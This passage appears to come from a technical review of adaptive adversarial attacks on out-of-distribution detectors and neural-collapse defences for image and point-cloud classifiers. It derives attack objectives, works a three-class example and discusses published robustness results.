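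The logic is sound for exact matching. The perturbed image stays within $\epsilon$ of the X-ray, so its distance from the reconstruction is at least the distance from the X-ray to Santa Claus minus $\epsilon$. But the attacker doesn't need an exact match, only features inside the accepted region and a reconstruction error below the threshold. An attacker who knows about the check can add it to the loss:

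$$\lVert h(x+\delta)-\mu_c\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert (x+\delta)-r(x+\delta)\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the autoencoder and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims.

Sehwag and colleagues had tried this kind of attack the year before on MagNet, Meng and Chen's defence against adversarial examples. MagNet compares each input with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Sehwag and colleagues added the reconstruction distance to their label loss and counted an attack as successful only if it got past MagNet and produced the chosen label. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and a budget of 8/255, the success rate was 92.5% from ImageNet pictures, 96.9% from VOC12, 97.3% from internet photographs and 93.9% from noise, but only 18.0% from MNIST digits.

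Attacks from the four sources that had succeeded against the CIFAR-10 classifier almost always failed against one trained on MNIST. Their success rate was between 0% and 1.2%, even with a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. The reconstruction distance of the OOD inputs was around ten times MagNet's threshold, and the attacker could not lower it while also reaching the target label. When Sehwag and colleagues first darkened the starting images so that their backgrounds resembled the black background of MNIST digits, success rose to at most 12%. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits reconstructs little else, whereas one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs probably reconstructs other photographs well too, so the attacker has many more images that can pass the check. MagNet's autoencoder also reads the pixels directly, while the argument of Liang and colleagues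 concerns a decoder that works from the matched vector, which could be harder to evade.

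## What distance, residual, angle and norm scores each ask of the attacker

Matching a class mean gets an OOD image past almost any detector that scores penultimate features, but it can be more work than the attacker needs to do. Most scores also accept some features that lie far from every class cluster, and an attacker who knows the formula can aim for whichever accepted features are cheapest to reach. To do this, the attacker replaces the squared distance to $\mu_c$ in the PGD loss with the detector's own score $S$. If high scores mean familiar, the attacker follows the gradient

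$$\nabla_\delta S = J(x+\delta)^\top\,\nabla_h S.$$

Detectors that run on the same network share its Jacobian and differ only in $\nabla_h S$, the direction in feature space that improves the score fastest.

Few researchers have measured attacks of this kind on the newer scores. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors, including the Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and ViM scores, but it attacked only the classifier and left adaptive attacks to the last level of a roadmap. There appears to be no published adaptive attack on NECO or NCI. The objectives given here for those two scores, and all the numbers in the three-class example below, come from the formulas, not from measurements on a trained network.

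### An example with three classes

Suppose a network has three features and three classes. The class means have length 1 and lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$\mu_1=(1,0,0),\quad \mu_2=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},0),\quad \mu_3=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},0).$$

The third axis is the residual direction. The global mean is at the origin, the final-layer weights equal the class means, and there are no bias terms. New in-distribution images scatter around their class mean with standard deviation 0.2 along each axis of the plane and 0.1 along the residual axis.

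An OOD image has the feature vector $(0.3, 0.1, 0.6)$, and the attacker considers shrinking the residual to 0.05, tripling the whole vector, or moving it close to $\mu_1$. The table's second column gives the approximate range that contains the scores of 95% of in-distribution images, and bold marks the values the detector accepts.

| Score | Accepts | Start: (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | Residual cut: (0.3, 0.1, 0.05) | Tripled: (0.9, 0.3, 1.8) | Near the mean: (0.95, 0.02, 0.05) |
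|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest mean | up to 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.83 | **0.07** |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | up to 7.8 | 48.5 | 12.8 | 326.5 | **0.3** |
| Relative Mahalanobis score | from −4.0 | −12.3 | −12.3 | **−0.8** | **1.6** |
| ViM | up to 1.1 | 6.4 | **−0.5** | 21.2 | **−0.7** |
| NECO (share of length in the plane) | from 0.98 | 0.47 | **0.99** | 0.47 | **0.999** |
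| Nearest-neighbour distance | up to 0.41 | 1.06 | **0.35** | 1.06 | **0.06** |
| Length | from 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.32 | **2.03** | **0.95** |
| NCI, with $\alpha=0.1$ | from 1.04 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.74 | **1.10** |

The nearest-neighbour row uses the direction of the class mean in place of the $k$-th stored vector. Cutting the residual gets past three of the eight scores, and tripling the feature vector gets past two others. Landing near the class mean gets past all eight. It moves the feature vector by 0.86, compared with 0.55 for cutting the residual and 1.36 for tripling. How much the pixels have to change for each move depends on the Jacobian.

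### Distance to a class mean

For the Mahalanobis score, the improving direction is

$$\nabla_h M = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c-h),$$

which generally does not point straight at the mean, because of the extra weight on low-variance directions. At the starting vector, the gap to $\mu_1$ is $(0.7,-0.1,-0.6)$, but the gradient is proportional to $(17.5,-2.5,-60)$, so the attack mostly shrinks the residual at first. That is sensible, because the residual accounts for 36 of the 48.5 units of squared distance. Cutting it to 0.05 brings the total down to 12.8, which is still too high because the feature is too far from $\mu_1$ within the plane.

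In three dimensions, the accepted region is a fairly tight ellipsoid around each mean, but in 512 dimensions it allows a much larger deviation in any single direction. If the features were Gaussian, the squared distance of an in-distribution image would average 512, and the detector would have to accept values up to about 566. An image that matched the mean in 511 directions could then sit almost 24 standard deviations away in the last one. In the example, the global mean is five standard deviations from every class mean, so a detector with 512 features would accept a feature vector there as long as the other directions matched. Real features are not Gaussian and engineers set the threshold from data, so the exact allowance will differ. The attacker gains because a real image's deviation is spread over hundreds of directions, and an attacked image can concentrate the same total in one.

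The relative Mahalanobis score has a different weakness. The covariance of all training features together is $\Sigma_0=\Sigma+\Sigma_B$, where $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means. If one expands $\mathrm{MD}_k-\mathrm{MD}_0$ using the Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting such a sum, $h$ appears only through the numbers

$$(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_G),\qquad c=1,\dots,C.$$

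At most $C-1$ of these are independent, so on a ten-class network with 512 features, the attacker has to control only nine numbers and can ignore the rest of the feature vector. This follows from the same cancellation that made the score better on clean images. In the example, the residual has no effect on the score, so cutting it leaves the score at −12.3. Tripling the whole feature happens to move the in-plane part to $(0.9, 0.3)$, close to $\mu_1$, and the detector accepts it even though its residual is 1.8, eighteen standard deviations out.

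The standard attack in *HALO* (2025) moves the class probabilities of OOD images away from the uniform distribution, which suits scores computed from those probabilities. The paper notes that the relative Mahalanobis score would need its own objective, but does not develop one because the standard attack already reduced that score's AUROC so much. The derivation above suggests why the attack also works on this score. In a collapsed network, the class probabilities depend on roughly the same $C-1$ directions as the relative score, so an attack that makes the classifier confident also tends to give the input an in-distribution relative score.

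### Residual length and share of length

To lower the residual score, the attacker moves the features along $-r(x)$, directly towards the principal subspace. Any vector in that subspace has a residual of zero, including the origin and the midpoint between two class means, so an input can get a perfect residual score without resembling any class.

Attacking the classifier alone gives the attacker no direct incentive to do this. Ben Ammar and colleagues explain that a feature vector splits into a part that the final layer uses and a part that the final layer's weights map to zero. The second part cannot affect the label, so the gradient of a classification loss with respect to it is zero. It changes only as a side effect of the pixel changes that move the first part.

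ViM adds the logits, and its improving direction has two parts:

$$-\nabla_h\Big(\alpha\lVert r\rVert-\ln\sum_c e^{l_c}\Big)=-\alpha\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}+\sum_c p_c\,w_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $c$. The first term shrinks the residual and the second pushes the feature along a weighted average of the class weights. Since $\alpha$ is the ratio of the average top logit to the average residual, it is about 12.5 in the example, and the residual dominates. Cutting it takes ViM from 6.4 to −0.5, well inside the accepted range, although the top logit is only 0.3 and a class mean would have 1.

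The logit term does not force the feature towards a single class either. The vector $(1,\sqrt3,0)$ has length 2 and points exactly between classes 1 and 2, so both have a logit of 1. ViM gives it a score of −1.72 and gives the mean of either class −1.37, so it rates this vector as more in-distribution than the class means.

For NECO, write $a$ for the length of the part inside the principal subspace and $b$ for the length of the part outside it. The score is $a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, so only the ratio $b/a$ matters. To reach a threshold $\tau$, the attacker needs

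$$b\le a\sqrt{1/\tau^2-1}.$$

At $\tau=0.98$, the residual can be at most a fifth of the in-plane length. The starting vector has in-plane length $a=0.32$ and residual $b=0.6$. Shrinking $b$ to 0.064 would be enough, while keeping $b$ fixed would require raising $a$ to almost 3. The attacker will therefore shrink the residual, and the resulting feature can lie between classes or be tiny, since even $(0.01, 0, 0)$ has a perfect score.

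NECO's transformer version multiplies the score by the largest logit, which keeps tiny vectors from scoring high but makes the score sensitive to length. Without bias terms, tripling a vector's length triples the score. In the example, this raises the score from 0.14 to 0.42, compared with 1 for a class mean.

### Angles and stored neighbours

The nearest-neighbour score depends only on the direction of the feature vector $h$, so the attacker just has to rotate $h$ until it points the same way as enough stored vectors. Rotating a shorter vector takes less movement, because a small change $v$ perpendicular to $h$ changes the unit vector $z$ by $v/\lVert h\rVert$. Shortening $h$ first therefore makes an angle-based score easier to satisfy, as cutting the residual does in the example.

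The $k$-th distance has a gradient almost everywhere, but it points towards one stored vector at a time, and a step towards that vector can push others out of reach. A smoother objective starts from the fact that the detector accepts the input exactly when at least $k$ stored vectors lie within the threshold distance $\eta$. The attacker replaces that count with

$$N(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma\big(s\,(\eta-\lVert z(x+\delta)-z_i\rVert)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

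and raises it. Each term is near 1 for a stored vector well inside the threshold and near 0 for one well outside, and $s$ controls how sharp the transition is.

This soft count adapts an attack by Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*. They attacked a classifier that labels an image by a vote of its nearest training images, so they also pushed the image away from neighbours of its original class. An OOD image has no original class, so the attacker can drop those terms. Sitawarin and Wagner took the $m$ training images from the class whose mean was closest, and fixed $\eta$ at the average distance from a training image to its $k$-th neighbour to avoid a new search at every step. A detector's threshold is already fixed, so an attack on a detector doesn't need this approximation.

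On MNIST digits, the attack cut the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which compared raw images by distance, from 95.7% to 9.9%, with an average Euclidean change of 6.6. Blending each image with the average image of another class cut accuracy to 5.9%, but the average change was 8.6 and the results looked more like the other class to a person.

Two other papers use gradients to attack nearest-neighbour classifiers. *AdvKnn* (2019) trains a small neural network to imitate the output of the nearest-neighbour search and differentiates through that network. *ASK* (2021) uses a soft nearest-neighbour loss, partly so that the attack can work when the attacker doesn't know $k$ or which layers the search uses. Both show that the search step doesn't prevent gradient attacks. But the attacks try to change the predicted label, not a familiarity score, so the papers don't measure how many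 OOD images would get past the nearest-neighbour detector.

### Length, and inputs far from the data

NCI combines an angle with a length. With the predicted class $c$ fixed, the attacker can rotate $h-\mu_G$ towards $w_c$, lengthen $h$, or do both. Liu and Qin point out that thresholding the angle term alone selects infinite cones around the weight vectors, and that the cones are wider for classes with larger weights. An attacker who can choose the class should therefore try those classes first. Distance from the class mean has no effect within a cone, so a feature a hundred times longer than any training feature can pass the threshold just as a training feature does.

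Because the detector adds the two terms, a gain in one can make up for a shortfall in the other. The angle term can't exceed $\lVert w_c\rVert$, but the length term $\alpha\lVert h\rVert_1$ is unbounded. In the example, tripling the starting vector raises NCI only from 0.54 to 0.74, but multiplying it by six gives 1.04, which is enough to pass without any change of direction. Small changes to many features can also raise the norm substantially. If all 512 features of a ResNet-18 increase by 0.01, the sum of absolute values grows by 5.12, while the vector moves a Euclidean distance of only 0.23. Liu and Qin choose $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 0.1, and with a smaller value the attacker must increase the norm more to gain the same score.

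The evidence about length is more direct for logits than for features. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) attacked a detector that uses the largest logit as its score. They tried raising the largest logit, the Euclidean length of the logit vector, and the logarithm of the highest class probability. Raising the length can backfire if the logit with the largest absolute value is negative, because the attack then makes it more negative, but this rarely happened. When the attacker perturbed only unknown images, the AUROC fell to 0.01.

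When Enevoldsen and colleagues instead applied the same kind of attack to both known and unknown images, the AUROC hardly changed because scores rose for both groups. But the attack could push the median score above the 99th percentile of the original scores, so a threshold set on clean data would have accepted most of the unknown images.

For a ReLU network with no limit on its inputs, lengthening needs no search at all. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that such a network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and computes one affine function in each. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $t$. The path $tx$ is a straight line, and a straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it. After finitely many crossings, the path stays in one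 region for good, and from then on

$$f(tx)=t\,Vx+a$$

for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. If no two rows of $V$ are identical, then for almost every $x$ one logit grows faster than all the others, and the probability of its class tends to 1.

The same argument applies to the penultimate features, since they are also a piecewise affine function of the input. Hein and colleagues did not work out the consequences for feature-geometry detectors, but they follow directly. Unless the linear part is zero, the length of $h(tx)$ grows without limit as $t$ grows, so a length score and NCI eventually accept the input. The direction of $h(tx)$ converges, so NECO and the nearest-neighbour score approach constants that may fall on either side of their thresholds. The distance to every class mean grows without limit, so the Mahalanobis score eventually rejects the input. For ViM, with features measured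 from its origin, the outcome depends on whether the top logit or the scaled residual grows faster. The tripled vector in the example shows the same pattern on a small scale, with ViM rising from 6.4 to 21.2.

A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), gives the classifier an extra class and proves that, far from the data, the extra class dominates the original ones. This corrects the classifier's confidence but doesn't protect a detector that thresholds the feature norm.

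Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. They scaled up images of uniform noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1, which takes most pixels out of the valid range. When they clipped the images back into the range, 99.9% of them still received a confidence above 95%. But multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it turns about 88% of the pixel values to full brightness, a far larger change than a budget such as 8/255 allows.

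On a 32×32 colour image, a budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows a change with a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. If no singular value of the Jacobian exceeds $s$ anywhere within this budget, the feature vector $h$ can lengthen by at most $1.74s$. Tripling $h$ from length $\ell$ means adding $2\ell$ in the direction of $h$, which requires $s\ge1.15\,\ell$. A given network may or may not allow this.

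### Combining scores or layers

An engineer might hope that an attacker who fools one score will trip another. If the detector requires every score to pass its own threshold, the attacker can minimize

$$\sum_j \max\big(0,\ \tau_j-S_j(h(x+\delta))\big),$$

with each score $S_j$ oriented so that high means familiar. A term drops to zero once its score passes, so the attack stops spending effort on it. The terms can pull against each other. In the example, cutting the residual lowers ViM but also shortens the vector from 0.68 to 0.32, which makes the length score worse. Combining scores therefore blocks the partial moves.

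Combining scores of the penultimate features can't block the class mean, which all these scores accept. However many scores the detector combines, the attacker never needs more effort than it takes to reach the part of a cluster that they all accept. If the detector adds the scores together, as NCI does, instead of thresholding each one, the attack can take much less effort, since a large gain in one score can make up for a failure in another.

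Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, measured a combined objective. Starting from correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, he made changes so large that people could no longer recognize the pictures, while a ResNet-18 kept the original label with full confidence. Detectors based on the highest class probability or on the logits flagged none of these images, and a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. He then added the Mahalanobis distance to the loss:

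$$\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{CE}(f(x'),y)+\lambda\,d_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x'),$$

where CE is the classification loss for the original label $y$. With $\lambda=0.001$, the Mahalanobis detector flagged none of the images and the network still kept the label on all of them. At $\lambda=0.05$, it kept the label on only 77%, and the detector based on class probability began to flag images (34% of them). So the two aims did conflict, but only when the distance term had far more weight than it needed.

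Borji's attack also got past a second Mahalanobis detector fitted on different data, but both detectors used the same network, so this is weaker evidence than transfer between networks. Unlike the attacks considered here, his required a change of *at least* a given size, with a Euclidean length of about 12, or roughly 55/255 per pixel value, and started from images of known classes. The experiment shows that a classification loss and a distance loss are compatible when the attacker can make large pixel changes, but it doesn't show that they are compatible within 8/255 of an OOD image.

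Adding layers is a more serious obstacle, because a class mean at the penultimate layer does not specify the features at earlier layers. In the linear model, each new layer adds rows to the Jacobian, and so adds equations for the attacker to satisfy. The shortest pixel change that solves them all never gets shorter as equations are added, and it usually gets longer. If a detector averages each channel over the image, the four stages of a ResNet-18 give 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers, or 960 in total. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so the linear model usually still has an exact solution, but that solution may exceed the perturbation budget.

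Sitawarin and Wagner tested a classifier of this type, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which searches for neighbours at every layer and also reports a credibility score, meant to be low for unusual inputs. An earlier attack matched the first-layer features of a single image from another class, in the hope that later layers would then match too. It left 16.0% accuracy on MNIST, with an average change of 3.46. An attack that summed the soft count over all layers left 0%, with an average change of 2.16, because the attacker needed only enough neighbours from another class at each layer, not a match to one particular image.

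Those less altered images still looked unusual, with an average credibility of 0.05, compared with 0.66 for clean digits. When the attack used a fixed budget and the average change rose to 3.38, credibility rose to 0.38. In this 2019 experiment, making the images look familiar at every layer as well as changing the label took pixel changes about 50% larger than changing the label alone. Borji's two-layer version got past every Mahalanobis-type detector he tried, at both layers, without losing the label on any image, but his changes to the pixels were much larger.

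## Whether tighter class clusters make the attack harder

Experiments by Su and colleagues, and a 2020 attack on a network trained to have compact, widely separated class clusters, give little support to the claim that neural collapse helps networks resist attack. Su and colleagues note that early papers on neural collapse, including the one that named it, made this claim. An engineer might want to keep attackers from reaching the class means, because an input whose features sit at a class mean gets past every score of the penultimate features. Neural collapse appears to do this without extra work, since it leaves wide empty gaps between tight clusters.

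### Distance between features and distance between images

The case for protection starts from the detector's threshold. If in-distribution features stay close to their class mean, the detector can accept only a small ball of radius $r$ around each mean without rejecting many in-distribution images. Suppose also that the network limits how fast features can move, so that $\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le K\lVert x-x'\rVert$ for some constant $K$. An attacked image must end within $r$ of some mean $\mu_c$, so its features must travel at least $\lVert h(x)-\mu_c\rVert-r$. They can travel at most $K\lVert\delta\rVert$, which gives

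$$\lVert\delta\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert h(x)-\mu_c\rVert-r}{K}.$$

Tighter clusters have a smaller $r$. If $K$ stays the same, the attacker must alter the pixels more when $r$ is smaller or when the clusters lie further from the OOD features.

Collapse does not guarantee that $K$ stays the same. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the final-layer weights by ten leaves every classification unchanged and puts the clusters ten times further apart. But it also makes $K$ ten times larger, so the attack is exactly as easy as before.

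Clusters that are tight relative to the distance between them don't by themselves make the attack harder. Suppose a network computes a single feature, $h=\tanh(k(b-0.5))$, where $b$ is the average brightness of the image and $\tanh$ maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Images of the bright class have $b$ between 0.52 and 0.54, and images of the dark class have $b$ between 0.46 and 0.48. With $k=1$, the spread of each class is about a third of the distance between the class centres. With $k=100$, the features of the bright class lie between 0.964 and 0.999, those of the dark class lie between −0.999 and −0.964, and the spread is under 2% of the distance. An OOD image with an average brightness of 0.50 has a feature of 0 in both networks, which in the second network is far from both compact clusters. But in either network, the attacker only has to brighten the image by 0.02, about 5/255,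 to move it into the bright cluster.

Collapse also gives the attacker one convenient target per class. Because the final-layer weights line up with the centred class means, an attacker who has the weights knows which directions to aim for without seeing any training data.

Tighter clusters allow a stricter threshold, but by less than the training features suggest, because the threshold has to accept in-distribution test images, whose features are more spread out. Further collapse of the training features does not shrink the accepted region unless the test features tighten too.

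### What an attack does to collapsed features

In work that first appeared in 2023, Su and colleagues tested how collapsed features respond to attack. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG, an older type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each network trained for 400 epochs (passes through the data), long enough to collapse, and they repeated every run three times. They then attacked the training images with ten PGD steps of size 2/255, raising the classification loss for the correct label, with a budget of 8/255, the most any pixel value could change. As a control, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the same images, so the noise was typically at least as large overall as the attack's changes.

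The noise barely affected the collapse measures. The attack reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%, and when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked features by true class, the tight clusters and the symmetric arrangement of the class means had disappeared. Attacks with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 did proportionally less damage.

When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked features by the label the network now gave them, the mean of each group again pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that wrong class. The deviations were on the order of ten degrees, while two class means of CIFAR-10 are 96.4 degrees apart. They call this cluster leaping. The loss did not guarantee this result, because it only pushed the features away from the correct class and could have left them between clusters. However, the group means varied in length, and some wrong labels were much more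 common than others.

A targeted attack, designed to remove that imbalance, moved every image of class 1 towards class 2, every image of class 2 towards class 3, and so on, with the last class moving to the first. It succeeded on every image. The means of the attacked groups had nearly equal angles between them and lined up with the final-layer weights, but their lengths remained unequal and the individual features did not form tight clusters. So on these networks, a change of 8/255 was enough to move any training image across the empty space to the side of a chosen class.

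### Robust training with and without collapse

Su and colleagues also applied adversarial training, which replaces the training images with attacked copies. When the network fitted both versions perfectly, the clean and attacked features formed simplex ETFs that coincided, though the attacked clusters were somewhat looser. Early in training, the angle between the clean and attacked means grew, because clean clusters were forming and attacks were beginning to pull images out of them. The angle then shrank as the network learned to resist the attacks.

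TRADES, another robust training method, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for differences between the network's predictions on a clean image and on its attacked copy. It also drove its training loss towards zero, but the collapse measures stayed roughly ten times higher than under adversarial training, and the class means did not approach a simplex ETF. TRADES still produced robustness, which standard training had not done despite producing collapse.

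The matching simplices also existed only on training data. On test images, the robust networks collapsed even less than the standard ones and classified fewer than 40% of attacked images correctly. A distance detector on such a network may need a wider acceptance region to keep accepting 95% of new in-distribution images. That would make the attack easier, partly offsetting the effect of the network's lower sensitivity.

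These experiments do not measure an attack on an OOD detector. Every starting image came from the training set, the attacker optimized the classifier's loss, and Su and colleagues computed no familiarity scores. The angles they report also describe group averages. Two features that point 40 degrees to either side of a class mean can average to the direction of that mean, but a detector that scores each one separately would probably reject both. The measurements of length and spread support only the weaker claim about direction, not the statement in the paper's introduction that targeted points land almost exactly on the target class mean.

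### Using the leftover irregularities

A detector could try to exploit the unequal lengths and the extra spread. Scores that depend only on direction, such as the nearest-neighbour score, can't see length at all. Distance to a class mean reflects both length and angle, since

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2=(\lVert h\rVert-\lVert\mu_c\rVert)^2+2\lVert h\rVert\lVert\mu_c\rVert(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Take an attacked feature vector that is 1.5 times as long as the class mean and points 11.4 degrees away from it. Its distance from the mean is 0.56 times the length of the mean, and about four-fifths of the squared distance comes from the length. A detector that accepts features only within half that length would reject this one, although its direction is nearly right. The NCI score of Liu and Qin would be less useful, because its length term raises the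 score of a vector that is too long.

The irregularities probably come from the loss that the attacker used. In a collapsed network, suppose the classes other than the target $t$ have equal probabilities. The gradient of the classification loss with respect to the features is then

$$-\frac{C}{C-1}\,(1-p_t)\,w_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class. Following it downhill moves the features along $w_t$, which explains the good alignment. But the loss keeps falling as the vector gets longer, so no particular length is best, and each image stops wherever its ten steps happen to take it.

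An adaptive attacker can minimize $\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2$ instead. This objective penalizes errors in length as well as angle, and it pulls every attacked image towards the same point, which also reduces the spread as far as the perturbation budget allows. The defender could respond by flagging features that lie unusually close to a mean, since those of real test images rarely do. The attacker could then stop a little earlier, or aim at the features of a real in-distribution image. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, used this kind of matching to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier and its attached detector together, with 100% success.

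Su and colleagues labelled images by the nearest class mean at each layer of a standard network. In the early layers, this method still labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, although the network itself misclassified all of the attacked training images. This suggests that, for many images, the attack moves the features to the wrong class only in later layers. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) builds a detector on this idea. The detector compares an input's path through the layers with the typical path of each class, and it detects attacked CIFAR-10 images with over 80% accuracy.

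An attacker who knows about such a detector can include the earlier layers in the objective, as Sitawarin and Wagner did for nearest-neighbour classifiers, but this requires larger pixel changes. An OOD image also has no correct class, so its early features may not resemble any class, which could make it easier to detect. Those features may instead be too general to tell the classes apart. The experiments with attacked in-distribution images don't show which is the case.

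### A loss with preset centres

Collapse under ordinary training is a by-product, so a fairer test of the protective argument is a network whose training aims for tight, distant clusters. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, published such a method at the ICLR conference in 2020. Before training starts, they fix one centre $\mu_c^*$ per class, all of the same length and with the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. With ten classes and enough features, this gives a simplex ETF. The network then minimizes

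$$\tfrac12\lVert h(x)-\mu_y^*\rVert^2$$

for each training image with label $y$, and it classifies a new image by its nearest centre. They call this the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss.

Their reasoning relies on an earlier finding that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones. The standard softmax loss depends only on differences between logits, and Pang and colleagues show that it lets features scatter thinly over the space. Under their loss, the density of training features from class $c$ at loss value $\ell$ is proportional to

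$$\frac{N_c\,q_c(\ell)}{\ell^{(p-1)/2}},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training images in the class, $q_c$ is the distribution of their loss values and $p$ is the number of features. The density grows very quickly as the loss falls, and they argue that each image then has enough neighbours for robust learning. However, the loss creates this density by squeezing the features together. The images themselves are no closer to each other in pixel space, where the attacker works.

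The reported results looked promising. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 after 50 steps of PGD. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, and a targeted attack aims for one chosen label.

| Training | No attack | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss | 92.9 | 3.6 | at most 1 | 2.6 |
| MMC loss, random centres | 92.3 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 11.6 |
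| MMC loss, maximally separated centres | 92.7 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 17.5 |
| Adversarial training, softmax loss | 83.7 | 47.8 | 69.8 | 16.0 |
| Adversarial training, MMC loss | 83.0 | 53.5 | 67.0 | 45.1 |

Comparing random with maximally separated centres seems to isolate the effect of separation, which was about six points at 8/255. Pang and colleagues described their attacks as adaptive. The untargeted version increased the distance from the correct centre, and the targeted version reduced the distance to the centre of a chosen wrong class. Running the attacks for 100 or 200 steps made little difference.

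Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the paper contained no analysis of adaptive attacks, and they reduced the accuracy of the MMC network to almost zero. They first looked at the network's logits, which are negative squared distances to the centres, and found that the largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Pang and colleagues gave the centres a length of 10, so with ten classes the squared distance between any two is $2\cdot 10^2\cdot(1+\tfrac19)\approx 222$. A softmax turns a gap that large into a probability of about $10^{-96}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the softmax loss then vanishes, so an attack that uses this loss makes no progress, even if a successful perturbation is very close. In the brightness example, $k=1000$ would have the same effect.

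Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimized

$$\lVert h(x+\delta)-\mu_i^*\rVert^2$$

for each wrong class $i$ in turn, counting the attack as successful if any of these runs changed the label. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. This is the class-mean attack on OOD images with a different starting point, and it worked against a network whose training had deliberately made the clusters compact and distant.

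Pang and colleagues' targeted loss is the same as this one up to a factor of one half, so the choice of loss can't fully explain why their attacks were so much weaker. Trying all nine wrong classes probably accounts for much of the gap. Their untargeted loss is also flawed because it rewards any movement away from the correct centre, even if the input moves towards no other class.

The break shows that the distance between centres gave little protection, but Tramèr and colleagues did not measure how many attacked images would also pass an OOD detector's distance threshold. A nearest-centre classifier changes its label as soon as the features are closer to a wrong centre than to the right one. On the straight line between two centres 14.9 units apart, that happens after 7.5 units. To pass a detector with a tight threshold, the features would have to move most of the remaining distance as well.

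### Collapse as a defence for point clouds

In *3D-ANC* (AAAI 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues return to the idea and apply it to point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Each object in their experiments has 2,048 points, and an attacker can move, add or delete some of them. They argue that existing classifiers are easy to attack because the features of different classes overlap.

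Their method replaces the classifier's final layer with weight vectors that form a simplex ETF, and its main loss pulls each feature towards the weight vector of its class. Some training classes are more than ten times larger than others, so the method lets the whole ETF rotate during training without changing its shape. A second loss term pulls each feature towards the mean of its own class and pushes it away from the nearest other mean, which helps with similar-looking classes such as desks and tables.

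They tested three networks on ModelNet40, a set of 40 object categories. The table shows accuracy in percent, without any defence and then with 3D-ANC. The five standard attacks move, add or delete points. The four shape-preserving attacks, which include ShapeInvariant, are designed to keep the object's surface looking natural.

| Network | Five standard attacks, average | Four shape-preserving attacks, average | ShapeInvariant alone |
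|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 39.5 → 78.8 | 24.7 → 63.6 | 18.7 → 53.0 |
| DGCNN | 27.2 → 80.9 | 22.5 → 54.8 | 2.5 → 28.4 |
| PCT | 47.5 → 77.3 | 32.3 → 56.8 | 3.6 → 24.6 |

On average, these gains are much larger than those of the other defences in the comparison, but the averages overstate the protection because an attacker can try several methods on each object and keep whichever works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends counting the most successful attack on each input. By that measure, accuracy can't exceed the lowest figure for any single attack, which is 53.0% for PointNet, 28.4% for DGCNN and 24.6% for PCT. Some other defences did better than 3D-ANC against particular attacks. Against GeoA3, another shape-preserving method, cleaning the input with a diffusion model kept DGCNN's accuracy at 61.4%, compared with 31.9% for 3D-ANC.

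Huang and colleagues did not report an adaptive attack. All nine attacks they tested already existed, and none is designed around the new final layer. The natural adaptive attack would follow Tramèr and colleagues and pull the features towards each of the other 39 weight vectors in turn. The extended version of the paper, *3D-ANC* (2025), also describes a filter that removes outlying points before classification, which the attack would have to deal with. On an undefended PointNet, the same kind of filter raised average accuracy under the standard attacks from 39.5% to 45.6%, so it could account for a small part of the defence's gain in accuracy.

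The fixed ETF layer and its loss added 38.1 of the 39.3 points gained on PointNet. As with the MMC loss, the defence changes the part of the network that supplies the attacker's gradients, so some or all of the gain may come from a mismatch between the old attacks and the new final layer. Only an adaptive attack could show how much of the gain is real.

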